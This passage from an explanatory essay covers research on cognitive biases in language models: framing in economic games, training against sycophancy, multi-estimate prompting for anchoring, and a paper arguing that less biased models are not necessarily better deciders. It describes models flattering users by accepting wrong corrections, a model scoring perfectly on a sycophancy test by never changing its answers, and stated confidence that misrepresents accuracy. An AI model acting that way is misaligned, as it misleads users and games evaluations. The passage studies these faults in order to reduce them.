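Changing the prompt moved the original model's prices the most and the moral version's the least. In a second task, about self-driving cars that might sacrifice their passengers to save more people, the self-interested and moral versions both approved of saving more lives. Of the two, only the self-interested version became less willing to buy such a car when its family would be at risk.

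A small set of computed choices can have effects well beyond the games that produced them. This is better evidence of transfer than the calibration experiments provide, but it isn't evidence about framing effects in the strict sense, because a prompt that encourages collusion contains information about what the user wants. Neither task tested whether the model became less prone to anchoring or gave more coherent probabilities.

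The original model's cooperation was also not necessarily a mistake, since a player may care about the other player's payoff. Its insensitivity to the payoffs is harder to justify, because even a generous player should care how much the other stands to gain. Training fixed this insensitivity by giving the model a definite goal. It did not establish which goal was right, and the two versions traded off the players' payoffs quite differently.

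### Training against sycophancy

Sycophancy is easier to target on factual questions because a program can check both the user's claim and the model's answer. Reductions in sycophancy can also carry over to new situations, as they did when Blank and colleagues reversed the preference labels and when Shapira, Cheng and Orgad switched off some of a model's weights.

But a model can get a perfect score on a sycophancy test by never changing its answers, even when a correction is valid. The weight experiment did make models less likely to accept valid corrections, and the label experiment didn't test for this.

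When training uses checkable rewards, a fairly simple safeguard is to include examples in which the user is right. Suppose that a model knows the answer to 70% of a set of questions, and that users suggest the correct answer half the time, whether or not the model knows it. If the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, a model that always agrees with the user averages 0.5, and one that always keeps its first answer averages 0.7. A model that keeps its answer when it knows and otherwise takes the user's suggestion gets 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.85. The reward therefore favours weighing the suggestion against what the model knows. If users were wrong in every training example, the model could learn to ignore them.

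This wouldn't help with feedback on a poem or advice about a quarrel, where there is no stored answer and users have the most reason to want agreement.

### Asking for several estimates

Prompts are much easier to change than models, but their effects are less dependable. For example, when Jhang asked models for five weighted estimates instead of one, anchoring fell greatly in Qwen3-8B but rose in gpt-oss-120b. Of the 45 tests he registered in advance, 11 confirmed an effect in a particular direction. Only one of those effects, a harmful one, exceeded the size he had specified as large enough to matter.

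In that test, the prompt stated that something had happened and then asked how likely it was, so the right answer was 100%. Asking gpt-oss-120b for five estimates increased its error. A spread of estimates expresses certainty poorly because any estimate below 100% lowers the average.

On other questions, the longer format made almost no difference. One item described Tomasz, a keen hiker who records every bird he sees, and asked how likely it was that he drove a lorry for a living and belonged to a birdwatching club. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 2% when asked for one estimate. When asked for five, it gave estimates from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%.

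A follow-up experiment separated the effect of asking for weights from the effect of using them. Asking for a weight with each estimate increased three kinds of error by 2 to 4 percentage points. Using those weights to calculate the average, instead of counting all five estimates equally, changed the errors by less than 0.1 percentage points. A researcher who compared only the two ways of averaging would have missed the harm caused by asking for weights.

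Prompts may still be useful despite these results. But as with the warnings in *CogBias*, a prompt that fixes one bias in one model may not work for another bias or another model.

### Would a less biased model decide better?

Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, question whether developers should try to remove these biases at all. They offer three main reasons:

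- Biases may be useful. People reach acceptable decisions in countless situations with the help of shortcuts, and a shortcut that fails in one context may work well in another.
- A model without a bias isn't neutral. If a self-driving car is heading towards three pedestrians and could swerve and hit one instead, staying on course is a choice, and so is swerving. Anyone who corrects a preference for inaction has to decide what should replace it.
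- Someone has to judge which biases are worth keeping. That judgment depends on what counts as a good outcome, and people in different cultures and circumstances may disagree.

They add that people already tend to trust automated advice too much, and that calling a model "unbiased" could make this worse.

The objection is right about some of the tests. Preferring a certain $3,000 to a gamble worth slightly more on average may be sensible, and a developer who trained that preference away would be imposing a taste for risk. Similarly, Lu and colleagues' two versions of GPT-4o disagree even though each follows its goal consistently.

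It is less convincing for tests of consistency. The deer dilemma requires only that a model's preference between the two outcomes stay the same when the default changes. Someone could make a self-driving car consistent in this way without deciding whether it should swerve. However, some people believe that causing a death is worse than allowing one. For them the default matters morally, so treating it as irrelevant means rejecting their view.

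Dentella and colleagues' example of framing compares a treatment with a 10% death rate to another with a 90% survival rate. They suggest that a doctor may have good reasons to present a treatment positively. That may be so, but the doctor knows that the two descriptions mean the same thing and chooses between them for the patient's benefit. If a model recommends the treatment under one description and rejects it under the other, whoever writes the prompt, possibly a drug company, can determine the recommendation by choosing the description.

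Shortcuts also make the most sense when time or information is limited. Language models sometimes face such limits, as the search agents with three tool calls did. But a model with all the relevant evidence in its prompt gets no obvious benefit from giving weight to an irrelevant number.

The objection is weakest against calibration training, because researchers can check stated confidence against outcomes. If a model's answers carry a stated confidence of 95% but only 60% of them are correct, the figure is misleading regardless of anyone's values. There may be reasons to express confidence differently to different people, but they don't justify giving a false number.

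Still, the paper's title is literally true. A model that answered 50% to every question about probability would show no anchoring, framing or hindsight bias, but its advice would be worthless. Even a well-calibrated model can know very little. Anyone who trains a model to be less biased therefore also needs to check that its decisions have improved, by measuring accuracy where there are right answers and the results of its decisions where there are not.
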